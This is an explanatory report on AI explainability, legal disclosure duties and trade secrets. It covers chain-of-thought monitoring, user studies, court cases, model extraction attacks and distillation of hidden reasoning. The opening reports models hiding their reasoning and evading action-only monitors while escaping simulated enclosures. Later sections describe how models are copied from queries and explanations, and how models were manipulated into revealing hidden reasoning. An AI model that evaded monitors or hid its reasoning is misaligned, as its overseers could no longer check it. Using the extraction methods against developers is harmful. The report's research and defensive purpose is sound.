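That protection is weakening, because newer models solve more hard problems without writing out their reasoning. The AI Security Institute also found that they have become better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) found that the ability to reason without writing closely follows improvements in pretraining, the first stage of training. If this continues, each stronger model will probably need to write down less of its reasoning.

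The institute still advises against abandoning written reasoning, because nothing else can fully replace it yet. When the institute told models to escape from weak simulated enclosures, recent ones more often got past a monitor that saw only their actions. The hint test needs repeating for each new version of a model, because the 2025 figures describe models that developers have since replaced.

### What people do with explanations

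Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, propose valuing an explanation by how much it improves decisions on a stated task. They separate how much an ideal user could improve with it from how much real people do. If the ideal user gains nothing, the explanation lacks useful information, and a better display won't help. If the ideal user gains but real people don't, real people aren't using the information it contains.

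Measuring how an explanation affects people requires an experiment in which some participants see it and others don't. The experimenter also needs a separate count of the wrong recommendations that participants accept, because overall accuracy can hide them. Suppose a model recommends whether to approve each of 100 loans and gets 80 right. Loan officers can accept or reverse each recommendation.

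| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Correct recommendations accepted, of 80 | 70 | 76 |
| Wrong recommendations accepted, of 20 | 10 | 16 |
| Correct decisions in total | 80 | 80 |

The officers are equally accurate with and without explanations, but with them they catch only 4 of the model's 20 errors instead of 10. The explanations make them trust the model more but don't help them tell good recommendations from bad ones.

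Bansal and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, asked people to judge the sentiment of reviews and answer law-school admission questions with help from an AI system about as accurate as they were. People did better with the system's help, but adding explanations did not improve their results further. Explanations made people more likely to accept the system's answer whether it was right or wrong.

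Even a model that people can read in full may not help them notice its mistakes. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh et al., 2021) reports a series of experiments in which 3,800 participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a simple model. Some could see how the model weighed each fact about an apartment, and others saw only its prediction, which was the same in both cases. Those who saw a model with few facts and visible weights were better at predicting what it would do. However, people who could see the weights were worse at noticing and correcting the model's large errors. The researchers suspected that the extra information distracted them from the apartment's unusual features. This counts against relying on a busy user to catch errors, but it doesn't refute Rudin's case for readable models, which an expert can examine at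 leisure before anyone uses them.

Experiments with language models have had similar results. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people answers to factual questions. Explanations increased their reliance on both right and wrong answers. People relied less on the wrong answers when the model also gave sources or when its explanation contained contradictions. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers and colleagues (2025) found that longer explanations made people more confident in an answer even when the answer was no more accurate. People's confidence matched accuracy better when the researchers changed the wording of the explanations to reflect the model's confidence.

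These participants were mostly not experts, and the stakes were low. A radiologist or a loan officer with years of experience might do better, but a developer who claims this should show it with the same kind of experiment. Sources seem to help because they give people something to check, which explanations often don't.

### Explanations as grounds for a challenge

In *The Case Against Explainability*, Wasserman Rozen, Elkin-Koren and Gilad-Bachrach (2023) argue more broadly against giving explanations to the people a model judges. They say that giving reasons in law has four purposes: to improve the decision, to let people challenge it, to respect human agency and to strengthen the decision-maker's authority. A judge who has to write down reasons may think more carefully, but a model computes the same output whether or not another program explains it afterwards. They conclude that machine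 explanations largely fail at the first three purposes but serve the fourth very well, so these explanations may persuade people to accept decisions they should question. They cite an experiment in which empty justifications from a computer made people more willing to comply, much as empty reasons did in the photocopier experiment.

Their argument gives too little weight to the people behind the model. A bank that knows it will have to give reasons may drop an input it would be embarrassed to defend, which changes its decisions. But this effect does, as they argue, come from the duty to explain rather than from any particular explanation.

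Defenders reply that an explanation at least lets people contest a decision. *The explanation dialogues* (State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues, 2025) examined this claim by asking legal experts about explanations of a credit decision. The experts found the explanations hard to understand and lacking in information, and judged them largely by whether they would help someone exercise their rights. The study was small, with nine questionnaires and six interviews.

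Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) examine the reply more closely in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* and show that counterfactuals, LIME and similar methods, even combined with sound common sense, can reveal only that an error exists somewhere near the applicant's case. Suppose an explanation reveals that asking for a larger loan would have raised the applicant's chance of approval. That seems absurd, and it suggests that the model is wrong about somebody. But the error may concern people who ask for larger loans, and the model may still be right to refuse this applicant.

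They identify other evidence that should persuade a bank to reverse a refusal by its own standards:

- Equally good models disagree about the applicant. If the bank could just as well have chosen any of ten models, and six of them would have approved the loan, its choice of model is a poor reason to refuse.
- The bank has a fact wrong, such as a missed payment that belongs to someone with the same name, and the correct fact would change the decision.
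- The model ignores something decisive. A student whom a program accuses of cheating may have dated drafts that show how they wrote the essay.

An ordinary explanation supplies none of these by itself. *Beyond Explanation* (2026) gives the example of an applicant who learns that the bank's reason for its decision was "insufficient credit history". The applicant can't check whether that assessment is accurate or find out how the bank treated similar people. The explanation helps a little by suggesting which record to ask for, but a copy of the data would be more useful.

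Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, similarly conclude that counterfactuals are an inefficient way to find errors in data or computation. Telling a loan applicant that a higher income would have led to approval won't help them discover a false record of a missed payment. Huang and Grote propose letting people test a limited number of their own counterfactuals on the model. An applicant who finds the false record could test the same application with the payment corrected. If the model approves it, the applicant has shown that the error caused the refusal. If the model still refuses, they know that correcting the record won't be enough, and can use their remaining tests to look for another reason.

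## What developers may lawfully keep secret

A rejected applicant may ask a bank for a copy of their data, or ask to run a few test queries on its model, and the bank may reply that the model is secret. Whether the bank can lawfully refuse on that ground depends on what it is withholding, from whom, and in which country.

### Trade secrets, patents, copyright and contracts

A trade secret is information that is valuable because it is secret and that its holder takes reasonable steps to keep secret. The holder doesn't have to register it, and protection lasts as long as the information stays secret. Almost any information can qualify, but as Hattingh (2026) explains in *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*, specific instructions are easier to claim than general descriptions, because rivals can copy instructions but gain little from knowing that they exist. A bank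 that guards the weights of its credit model could probably claim them as a trade secret, but almost certainly couldn't claim the fact that the model considers income.

Trade-secret law forbids people to obtain a secret by improper means, such as theft or breach of confidence, or to disclose or use it without consent. It allows them to work the secret out for themselves. In the United States, the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 treats reverse engineering and independent discovery as lawful. The European Union's directive of the same year lets people study and test a product they lawfully possess, unless they are under a valid duty not to. An assessor who learns from a thousand permitted queries that a model penalises short employment has therefore not obtained that information by improper means.

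Unlike a trade secret, a patent requires the inventor to publish a description detailed enough for a skilled person to reproduce the invention. In return, the inventor can stop others from using it, usually for 20 years from the application. Such descriptions would help assessors, but developers have reasons to prefer secrecy. The US Supreme Court held in 2014, in *Alice v. CLS Bank*, that running an abstract idea on an ordinary computer doesn't make it patentable. It is also hard to catch a rival who uses a patented training method on its own servers. Even a developer that patents a method need not disclose any product's weights.

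Copyright protects program code as written, but not the method the code carries out, so an assessor may not copy the program freely but may describe what it does. The protection can last for most of a century or longer. Copyright doesn't require developers to reveal trade secrets in their code, since the US Copyright Office accepts registrations with those parts blacked out. Whether copyright covers a model's weights is unsettled, because a training procedure sets them rather than a person.

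A contract binds only the people who agree to it, but it can forbid things that the other three kinds of protection allow, so it often causes outside assessors the most trouble.

### What stops an assessor in practice

A developer can usually refuse to show its code or weights without relying on intellectual-property law, because a private company has no general duty to disclose them. Trade-secret law becomes important when a statute or court imposes such a duty and the developer asks for an exception.

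Withholding the source code often hinders an assessor less than withholding the weights. The code mostly shows how the developer trained and runs the model, whereas a verifier needs the weights. An assessor can run performance tests without either, as long as they can send the model queries.

Public bodies have to answer requests for their records, which gives outsiders more leverage. In Texas, according to the Attorney General, an agency may withhold information as a trade secret only if there is specific factual evidence that it is one, and a promise of confidentiality to the supplier is not enough. But an agency can't release what it doesn't hold, and Houston's school district turned down repeated requests for a scoring formula partly because its supplier had never shared it. A public body that buys a model should therefore write access for assessors into the purchase contract, while it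 can still choose another supplier.

Licences can also forbid testing or reverse engineering, and how far such terms can be enforced depends on the country. SAS, the American company that supplied Houston's formula, sued a British rival, World Programming, in both Europe and the United States. World Programming had bought a licence for SAS's statistics software and studied its behaviour in order to write a program that did the same job. In 2012 the EU's Court of Justice held that a licence holder may observe, study and test a program to learn the ideas behind it, even if the contract forbids it. In 2017 an American appeals court upheld a ruling that World Programming had broken the licence's ban on reverse engineering. SAS won a judgment of about $79 million on that claim and a related fraud claim.

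The European rule covers people who lawfully use a copy of a program. Whether it also protects someone who queries a model over the internet is less clear. Developers have a legitimate reason to set restrictive terms for such queries, because a competitor can copy a model from its answers, and an assessor's queries may look much like a competitor's.

Companies have used contract terms against researchers too. X Corp. sued two nonprofit organisations, partly for breach of contract, after they collected posts from its platform to study hate speech. Law360's *9th Circ. Judges Doubt X's Claims Against Anti-Hate Group* reports that appeal judges sounded sceptical of the company's case. Even a weak claim can deter a researcher who can't afford lawyers. A company can also close the researcher's account, which costs less than suing.

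*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers promise not to sue researchers who test models in good faith and report dangerous faults responsibly, and not to suspend their accounts. The second promise is necessary because researchers who are safe from lawsuits still can't test a model without an account. The proposal's weakness is that it relies on developers to volunteer, and developers with a lot to hide have less reason than others to do so.

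Researchers also asked for an exemption from the American law against bypassing digital locks. The Copyright Office recommended against it in 2024, largely because the difficulties the researchers described came from terms of service and account bans rather than from that law. An assessor should therefore get written permission before testing, both to run the tests and to publish bad results.

### A secret score in a criminal sentence

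The best-known American dispute over a secret model is *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis*, which the Wisconsin Supreme Court decided in 2016. Prosecutors said that Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, trying to flee an officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The report prepared for his sentencing included three COMPAS risk scores, all high. The judge mentioned the scores, the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's record under supervision when ruling out probation. The sentence was six years in prison followed by five under supervision.

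Northpointe treated the weighting of the factors as a trade secret. Loomis argued that this violated his constitutional right to due process, because he couldn't check the accuracy of the information behind his sentence. The court rejected this argument because Loomis had received the same report as the judge, with a list of 21 questions and answers, such as how many times the police had arrested him (12). He could correct any wrong answer and argue that the scores were mistaken.

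Judges in Wisconsin may therefore consider the scores, but may not let them determine whether an offender can live safely in the community. The court also required each report to include warnings to judges that the weighting is secret, that nobody had yet validated the program on Wisconsin's population, that some studies questioned its treatment of minority offenders, and that such tools need regular checks as populations change.

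The court's reasoning about accuracy is weak, because correct answers don't guarantee a correct score. If the program counted every arrest twice by mistake, the score would be wrong even though the "12" on the report was right. A judge also can't tell from the warnings how much to discount a score.

Wisconsin could have done the missing validation study despite Northpointe's secrecy, since it needed only old scores and records of later arrests to measure how well the program predicted. The secrecy did prevent an explanation of Loomis's own scores. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017, so the Wisconsin ruling stands, but it doesn't bind other states. In 2021 a New Jersey appeals court ordered the maker of a DNA-analysis program to let a defendant's experts examine its source code in confidence.

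### Teachers who could not check their scores

Ten months after the Wisconsin ruling, the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas was much less willing to accept a secret score in *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017). From 2011 to 2015, Houston rated teachers partly by how much their students' test results improved compared with the state average. SAS calculated the scores and kept the formula secret from both the district and the teachers. The district aimed to retain no more than 15 per cent of teachers with ineffective scores. In the three school years up to 2014, between 20 and 25 per cent of these teachers left each year.

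The district admitted that it never audited the scores and that teachers couldn't reproduce them. The teachers' own expert had also failed to reproduce them, despite having far more access to the code than any teacher would get. Each score also depended on the results of other teachers' students, so checking one score would have required the data behind all of them. When the district found an error, it would not promptly correct it, because having SAS rerun the whole analysis would have cost money and might have changed other teachers' scores.

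The court followed a 1982 case about two air traffic controllers who lost their jobs over drug tests. The laboratory's samples no longer existed, and an appeals court held that the controllers should have had the chance to test them independently. By the same reasoning, a teacher facing dismissal needed a way to check the score. But SAS didn't have to reveal anything. If a public body's use of a secret formula can't meet the minimum standard of due process, the court wrote, the remedy is to "overturn the policy, while leaving the trade secrets intact".

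The decision let the claim go to trial and was not a final judgment. The court threw out the teachers' other claims, including one that the scores had no rational connection to good teaching, because the constitution allows governments to use imprecise methods. The parties then settled. According to the teachers' union AFT, the district agreed not to dismiss teachers over these scores as long as the teachers couldn't independently test or challenge them.

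Differences in the facts help reconcile the two rulings. Loomis could check the information about himself, and the sentencing judge gave reasons other than the score. Houston's teachers couldn't check theirs, and because the district had targets for removing teachers with low scores, the court didn't accept its claim that the score was only one factor. An assessor can test such a claim by counting how often officials decide against the score. If they do so in only 2 of 1,000 cases, the score effectively determines the decision.

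Both cases rested on a constitutional right that binds public bodies. A private American bank can keep its formula secret from applicants, but the Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles rejected applicants to specific reasons for the decision.

### An explanation is more than an algorithm

European data-protection law covers private companies too. An Austrian mobile-phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people in this position a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had not provided this information, and another court asked the EU's highest court what Dun & Bradstreet had to do.

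*Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on its judgment in case C-203/22, states that a company that assesses credit automatically must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which personal data it used and how. The company might do this with a counterfactual explanation, which tells the customer how far different data would have changed the result. Handing over the algorithm isn't enough, because it would be neither concise nor intelligible.

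A company that objects to disclosure because of trade secrecy must give the disputed material to the supervisory authority or a court, which weighs the company's interests against the customer's and decides how much the customer may see. Member states may not have a general rule that denies access whenever disclosure would compromise a trade secret. This differs considerably from *Loomis*, where Northpointe's own claim of secrecy was enough to keep the weighting from the defendant and the judge.

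The word "actually" also implies that the explanation must be faithful. But the press release sets out no test of faithfulness, and a company can still choose among many true counterfactuals. An authority that obtains the disputed material could test the explanation on the model, which the customer usually can't do.

### California's training-data law and xAI

A current dispute in the United States concerns what developers must tell the public. California's Assembly Bill 2013, in force since 1 January 2026, requires developers of publicly available generative AI to publish a "high-level summary" of their training data. The summary must cover, among other things, the sources or owners of the data, its size, whether it contains personal information or copyrighted works, and when the developer collected it (PPC Land, *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*, 2026). Hattingh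 notes that the law makes no exception for trade secrets.

On 29 December 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the law. The next day it published a summary that it said revealed no trade secrets, but it argued that full compliance would reveal them. It claimed that the law takes its property without compensation, compels it to speak and is too vague. On 4 March 2026 federal judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continues.

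The property claim has a serious basis, because the US Supreme Court accepted in 1984 that trade secrets can be property. But PPC Land reports that xAI relied on generalities about the industry and never identified a dataset or cleaning method that was distinctively its own. Hattingh gives the example of a developer with a clever new rule for filtering data, which can disclose that it filters its data without disclosing the rule. Sokhansanj (2026) points out in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* that OpenAI and Anthropic have published summaries without apparent difficulty, which also counts against xAI.

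If xAI identifies a real secret, a court would weigh the economic damage, the public purpose of the law, and whether the company could reasonably have expected secrecy when it invested. The last factor may help xAI, because the law covers models released as early as 2022, before California passed it.

The claim about speech is more dangerous for transparency laws in general. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) describes three standards that American courts apply when a government makes a company say something. Under strict scrutiny, the government needs a compelling reason and a narrowly drawn law, and it rarely wins. Under intermediate scrutiny, which covers commercial speech, it needs a substantial interest and must not demand more than necessary. The most lenient standard lets it require factual, uncontroversial statements that are reasonably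 related to a substantial interest and not unduly burdensome. Judge Bernal applied intermediate scrutiny. He found that xAI hadn't shown it was likely to win, but that it had "a distinct possibility" of doing so.

The Ninth Circuit appeals court heard xAI's appeal on 18 November 2026. Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026) reports that the court had published no decision by 28 November and that the duty to disclose remains in force. One judge asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. The appeal concerns only temporary relief, so even a ruling for xAI wouldn't settle the case.

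Nine days before that hearing, the same court ruled on California's climate-disclosure laws. Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements* reports that California can require companies to disclose greenhouse gases from their own operations and the energy they buy, but for now not their indirect emissions or climate-related financial risks. According to the Dispute Index's *California SB 253 and SB 261 climate disclosure ruling, Ninth Circuit* (2026), the court found the blocked requirements likely unconstitutional. The ruling resembles a pattern Sokhansanj and Arnold see in earlier cases, where it is legally safer to require facts about a company's own product than judgements about risk or harm. Dataset sources and dates are such facts, so the ruling is mildly encouraging for California, but one ruling about emissions is weak evidence of how judges will treat AI.

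Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* warns that a broad win for xAI on free-speech grounds could also threaten the safety-disclosure laws of California, New York and Illinois. A win on property or vagueness grounds would probably do less damage elsewhere.

The summaries the law requires are of modest use to an assessor. MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026) reports that AI researchers who support the law argue that undisclosed training data can hide benchmark contamination. A summary that gives the date collection ended helps, because the data can't include the answers to a test written after that date. But the law doesn't require a list of individual works, so a summary can't show that an older test was left out of the data. OpenAI's summary groups its sources into broad types, such as public material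 and data from partners, and gives a start date of around 2018, which is consistent with almost any degree of contamination.

### What the newer safety laws let developers redact

California's SB 53, also in force since 1 January 2026, concerns catastrophic risks from models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have the most extensive duties. They must publish a framework for managing these risks and, with each new model of this size, summaries of their risk assessments and the role of outside evaluators.

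Unlike the training-data law, SB 53 lets developers redact trade secrets from what they publish, as Sokhansanj notes. They may also redact for reasons such as cybersecurity and public safety. They must describe the kind of information they removed and why, as far as those reasons allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. An assessor can therefore see that something is missing and ask whether a conclusion depends on it, as METR did with Anthropic's redactions. But no outsider has to confirm before publication that a redacted passage contains a trade secret.

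The EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when an organisation uses certain high-risk systems, including credit-scoring models, to help make a decision that significantly affects them. The organisation must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Unlike the GDPR right, which covers fully automated decisions, this one also applies when a person decides with a machine's help, provided no other EU law already gives the same right.

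Under the Act's original timetable, this right was to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the core rules for these high-risk systems until as late as December 2027. The amended text gives the date that now applies to each kind of system.

Since 2 August 2025, developers of general-purpose models have had to publish a summary of their training content. For models already on the market by then, developers have until 2 August 2027.

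Under the Act, regulators may demand the source code of a high-risk system if they need it to judge compliance and if testing and documents have not been enough. They must then protect any trade secrets it contains. The developer can still keep the code from the public and competitors.

### Whether developers should have this much protection

The argument from investment is strongest where disclosure would let a rival reproduce something expensive. Weights are the clearest example, followed by methods for choosing and cleaning data. Popular AI reports xAI's claim that even a partial account of its data sources could show competitors what to collect. The argument is much weaker for a default rate or an approval gap between men and women, because those figures may embarrass a bank but wouldn't let a rival rebuild its model.

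The risk that applicants will game a model is a good reason to hide inputs they can easily fake. If a credit model favours people who apply from an expensive phone, applicants who know this can borrow one. But publishing a rule that favours people who pay their debts on time may just encourage them to pay. The risk comes from applicants learning the rule, so it gives a bank no reason to withhold the rule from an assessor who will keep it confidential.

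Small firms may have more to fear from disclosure. A start-up may have only one good method and no money for a patent lawsuit, and a large competitor with more computers and customers could make better use of the method once it was public. Paperwork also takes up a larger share of a small firm's budget. Lawmakers can exempt small companies from the most extensive duties, as SB 53 does, but California's training-data law applies to developers of any size. Secrecy can hurt small firms too, because a newcomer with a fairer model has trouble proving that it is fairer if nobody may test the market leader's model.

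All these arguments are much stronger against publishing the material than against showing it in confidence to a regulator or an expert. Hattingh likewise concedes to xAI that disclosure to regulators might satisfy part of the public's interest.

The legal scholar Sonia Katyal has made one of the fullest cases against secrecy. In *The Paradox of Source Code Secrecy* (2019), she traces how developers came to depend on trade secrets as courts limited what patents and copyright could do for software. The public lost by this change, because a patent reveals the invention and then expires. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) argues that the conflict is now between intellectual property and civil rights. People who suspect that a system discriminated against them can't find out, because the evidence is protected by trade secret law, which mainly serves to settle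 disputes between competitors.

Katyal expected little help from government and looked instead to companies, through codes of conduct, assessments of a system's effects on people, and protection for whistleblowers. The Defend Trade Secrets Act already shields employees who reveal a secret in confidence to the government or a lawyer to report a suspected breach of the law. Employees often have access and knowledge that outsiders lack, but they can report only what they have noticed, and nobody will notice a one-point gap in approval rates until somebody measures it. Companies can also decline to adopt codes of conduct, just as they can decline to adopt the researchers' safe harbour. The laws that California and the EU have since passed suggest that Katyal was too pessimistic about legislators, although much of what they require is still fairly general.

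The argument is most persuasive for decisions by public bodies, which can take away someone's liberty or job and can't be avoided by going to a competitor. The Houston court's solution suits those cases because it lets a company keep its secret but requires a government that wants to act on the results to buy a system people can check.

### Which evidence each duty produces

| Duty | Evidence | Who receives it | What the owner can still withhold |
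|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, after *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* | Explanation | The person affected | Trade secrets, if an authority or court agrees |
| AI Act, right to an explanation | Explanation | The person affected | Details beyond the system's role and the main elements of the decision |
| Equal Credit Opportunity Act | Explanation | The refused applicant | The formula |
| SB 53, risk summaries | Mostly performance evidence | The public | Trade secrets, with a note of what is missing |
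| *Loomis* warnings | Notice of gaps in the performance evidence | The sentencing judge | The weighting of factors |
| Houston settlement | A chance to test or challenge the score | The teacher | Everything, if the district dismisses nobody over the score |
| AB 2013, training-data summary | Background for judging performance evidence | The public | Anything more detailed than a high-level summary |

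None of these duties requires a formal guarantee, and lawmakers have no specification of "fair" or "safe" that a developer could prove a system meets. An assessor who wants to prove even a narrow property will usually need the model's weights. Some regulators and courts can demand them, but any other assessor needs the developer's consent.

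## How much each kind of evidence gives away

Developers who refuse an assessor's request often say that a competitor could learn too much from the answer. In 2017 Doshi-Velez and colleagues thought that explanations carried little of this risk. For example, someone can find out whether race affected a loan decision by submitting the same application with a different race and comparing the results, without looking inside the model.

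A comparison that answers one question shows how a credit model treats one applicant, which isn't enough for a rival to rebuild the model. But a rival can ask many questions, and copying a simple model takes surprisingly few.

### Copying a formula that adds up points

Suppose a bank scores applicants with the formula 5 + 30 × income + 20 × record, where income is 1 for a high income, record is 1 for a clean record, and each is 0 otherwise. A competitor doesn't know the three numbers but can see the scores. An application with neither a high income nor a clean record scores 5, which is the constant. One with only a high income scores 35, so income is worth 30, and one with only a clean record scores 25, so the record is worth 20. A formula with d inputs has d + 1 unknown numbers, and d + 1 suitable queries recover them all, so a model with 20 inputs takes 21 applications.

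Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, showed that this works on commercial services. Many models report a probability p instead of a score, but in logistic regression, the standard model of this type, ln(p/(1 − p)) is still a weighted sum of the inputs. The researchers trained models in their own Amazon accounts, then copied them through the public interface. One copy took 1,485 queries and two and a half minutes, and agreed with the original on every input they tested. They also copied a decision tree for German credit data from another service, BigML, with 1,150 queries. The tree's confidence values helped them identify which branch had produced each answer.

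An owner can slow copying by having the system return only its decision. Tramèr and colleagues needed up to 100 times as many queries to copy systems restricted in this way, but their copies still matched the originals on more than 99 per cent of possible inputs. Trade-secret law often doesn't forbid copying a system this way.

Explanations make copying faster. If the bank reports the exact weight of each input along with the score, the competitor needs only one query. It reads off the weights, 30 and 20, and subtracts the weighted inputs from the score to get the constant. Without the score, it learns the weights but not the constant. Shapley values are nearly as revealing. In a formula of this type, an input's credit is its weight multiplied by the difference between the applicant's value and the comparison group's average, so two explained applications that differ in every input reveal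 all the weights.

A counterfactual can reveal the rule even if the bank never shows a score. Suppose it refuses someone who earns £30,000 and has been in their job for one year, and says that the closest successful application would have had £50,000 and two years. If the bank measures closeness as straight-line distance, counting £10,000 as equal to one year, the shortest route to the pass line meets it at a right angle. The route goes two steps in income for every step in years, so income counts twice as much, and the rule must be

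2 × income (in £10,000s) + years ≥ 12.

Otto, Kurtz and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries*, proved that one counterfactual is enough to reconstruct any linear model under smooth distance measures of this kind. If the bank instead measures distance by adding up the changes to each fact, the closest successful application usually differs in only one fact, and the number of queries needed grows with the number of facts. A bank can therefore give counterfactuals and still protect its model a little by choosing this measure. *From Counterfactuals to Trees* (2025) describes a way to exactly reconstruct decision trees, and even collections of them, from the closest counterfactuals.

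### Copying a network from its gradients

Neural networks are harder to copy, but explanations still help. The simplest saliency maps show the gradient, which is how much the output would change for a small increase in each input. *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (Milli, Schmidt and colleagues, 2018) shows how to rebuild a network from these gradients.

The two-unit network from the section on proofs shows how gradients can reveal a network's units. Its output is max(0, x1 − x2) + max(0, x1 + x2 − 1). Where only the first unit is active, the gradient is (1, −1). Where both are active, it is (2, 0). The difference, (1, 1), gives the second unit's weights. A competitor can draw a line through the space of inputs, ask for gradients along it, and keep halving the interval in which the gradient changes until only one unit switches on or off there. The change in gradient across that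 interval then reveals that unit.

Milli and colleagues proved that this recovers a network with one hidden layer of h units from a number of queries proportional to h log h, however many inputs the network has. The proof covers only networks without constants like the −1 above, in which no unit's weights are a combination of the others'. The competitor could work out everything in the explanation from the scores alone, but would need roughly d times as many queries for d inputs.

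A cruder method, used for larger networks, trains a new network to match the original's answers and gradients. On handwritten digits, a copy of a small image network reached 95 per cent accuracy after 10 queries that returned gradients, but needed 1,000 queries when it was given only answers. For two larger networks trained on colour photographs, gradients cut the number of queries only about tenfold. Smoothing the gradients to make a clearer picture gave practically no protection against copying.

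*SoK* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2026), a review of 25 studies of attacks that use explanations, warns against ranking explanation methods by risk. In one of those studies, gradients reduced the number of queries needed to copy a photograph classifier from 20 million to 2.5 million, which is still a lot. Some processed gradients hardly helped on the harder images. A saliency map that doesn't depend on the model's weights, like the ones that failed the randomisation test, can't reveal them, but it is useless to an assessor for the same reason.

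The usual defences against copying a model are weak. Limiting the number of queries helps less when each answer gives more information, and a competitor can spread its queries over many accounts. Switching off explanations doesn't prevent a competitor from computing its own from the model's answers. In another of the reviewed studies, slightly distorting the explanations changed the copy's accuracy by at most 0.65 percentage points.

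Explanations can also expose the applicant. Suppose each £1,000 of income adds half a point to an applicant's score, the comparison group's average income is £40,000, and a stolen report shows that income lowered this applicant's score by 8 points. The thief can work out that the applicant earns £24,000. Oksuz and colleagues describe researchers who used a similar method to reconstruct people's data from Shapley reports on Google, Microsoft and IBM services. A bank should therefore protect an explanation as carefully as the application.

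### True explanations that reveal less

Readable models reveal the most, because a full and honest reason for one decision applies to everyone in the same position. If a bank refuses anyone with an income below 5,000, an applicant who learns this rule can predict that everyone else below that income will be refused. Zhong and colleagues designed a method called Faithful Defense to limit how much such reasons reveal.

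The method adds conditions that are true of the applicant. Someone aged 19 might hear that the model refuses people with an income below 5,000 who are 20 or younger. The model does refuse all of them, but the explanation doesn't reveal that it also refuses older people with the same income. The program chooses the extra conditions so that as few people as possible in the bank's data meet them all. If an earlier explanation already covers a new applicant, the program repeats it so that a competitor learns nothing more.

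Zhong and colleagues tested the method on three credit datasets, against attackers who used three strategies and could make 2,000 queries. On the two larger datasets, the attackers' copies usually made more mistakes than copies made when the bank gave out its actual rules, and sometimes the explanations helped the attackers hardly more than no explanation. The benefit was less clear on the smallest dataset, which has 480 applicants. The explanations never wrongly predicted a refusal, whereas rules from LIME did so for between 3 and 20 per cent of the applicants the model approved.

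The researchers acknowledge that enough queries will defeat any such defence. They also decided not to tell applicants what to change, partly because doing so would reveal which facts the model uses.

The extra conditions can also mislead applicants, which is a more serious problem. The 19-year-old may conclude that waiting until 21 would help, although age played no part in the decision. If an assessor tests the explanation on other applicants, it will predict every refusal correctly, but changing only the age will not change the decision. The method therefore satisfies its designers' definition of faithfulness but not the causal one that Doshi-Velez and colleagues used. A bank could reduce the harm by marking which conditions come from the rule, but that would reveal the rule.

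### Why developers hide a language model's reasoning

A language model's written reasoning is the explanation most valuable to a rival, who can use it for distillation, which means training one model on another's output. Reasoning is especially useful for this because it contains steps that the final answer leaves out. When OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, it showed users only a summary of the reasoning and cited competitive advantage as one reason.

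The Chinese company DeepSeek published its R1 model in January 2025 with the weights and full reasoning. It also showed how useful the reasoning is by training smaller models on about 800,000 examples, most of them reasoning from R1. OpenAI said that month that it had evidence of DeepSeek distilling OpenAI's models. DeepSeek's researchers later told *Nature*'s reviewers that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning from OpenAI's models, although its training data from the web probably included some AI-generated text.

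Accusations of distillation grew in 2026. In February, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). In some prompts, DeepSeek asked Claude to imagine and write out the reasoning behind a finished answer. In September, the American agencies NSA, CISA and FBI named six Chinese companies in a joint advisory and called distillation the core of the companies' strategy. According to Martindale's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026), China warned of countermeasures if the United States tried to constrain Chinese models.

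The accusers have commercial or political interests in the matter. Anthropic describes its evidence, such as network addresses and shared payment methods, but its post doesn't include the data outsiders would need to check who was responsible.

Attempts to extract hidden reasoning are easier to confirm. At the end of September, OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* described operators who manipulated the company's models into reproducing the models' hidden reasoning, without breaking any encryption. *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* (Townsend, 2026) recounts that in October outside researchers reported a flaw that let them move reasoning from one OpenAI model to another.

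OpenAI set out its defences on 20 November in *Combatting adversarial distillation*. In its internal test, attempts to extract reasoning succeeded 54.0 per cent of the time with GPT-6 Astra and 0.2 per cent with GPT-6.2 Astra, according to O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*. OpenAI also found that student models trained on exact reasoning did better than those trained on summaries. This supports the company's case for secrecy, but also shows that the summaries leave out useful information.

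### What this costs an outside assessor

An assessor may need the information that the summaries leave out. In the hint test, for example, an assessor who can read only a summary can't tell whether the model failed to mention the hint or the summary left it out. O'Shei adds that an agent's written reasoning often contains the first sign that it is going wrong, so users who can't see the reasoning may stop the agent too late.

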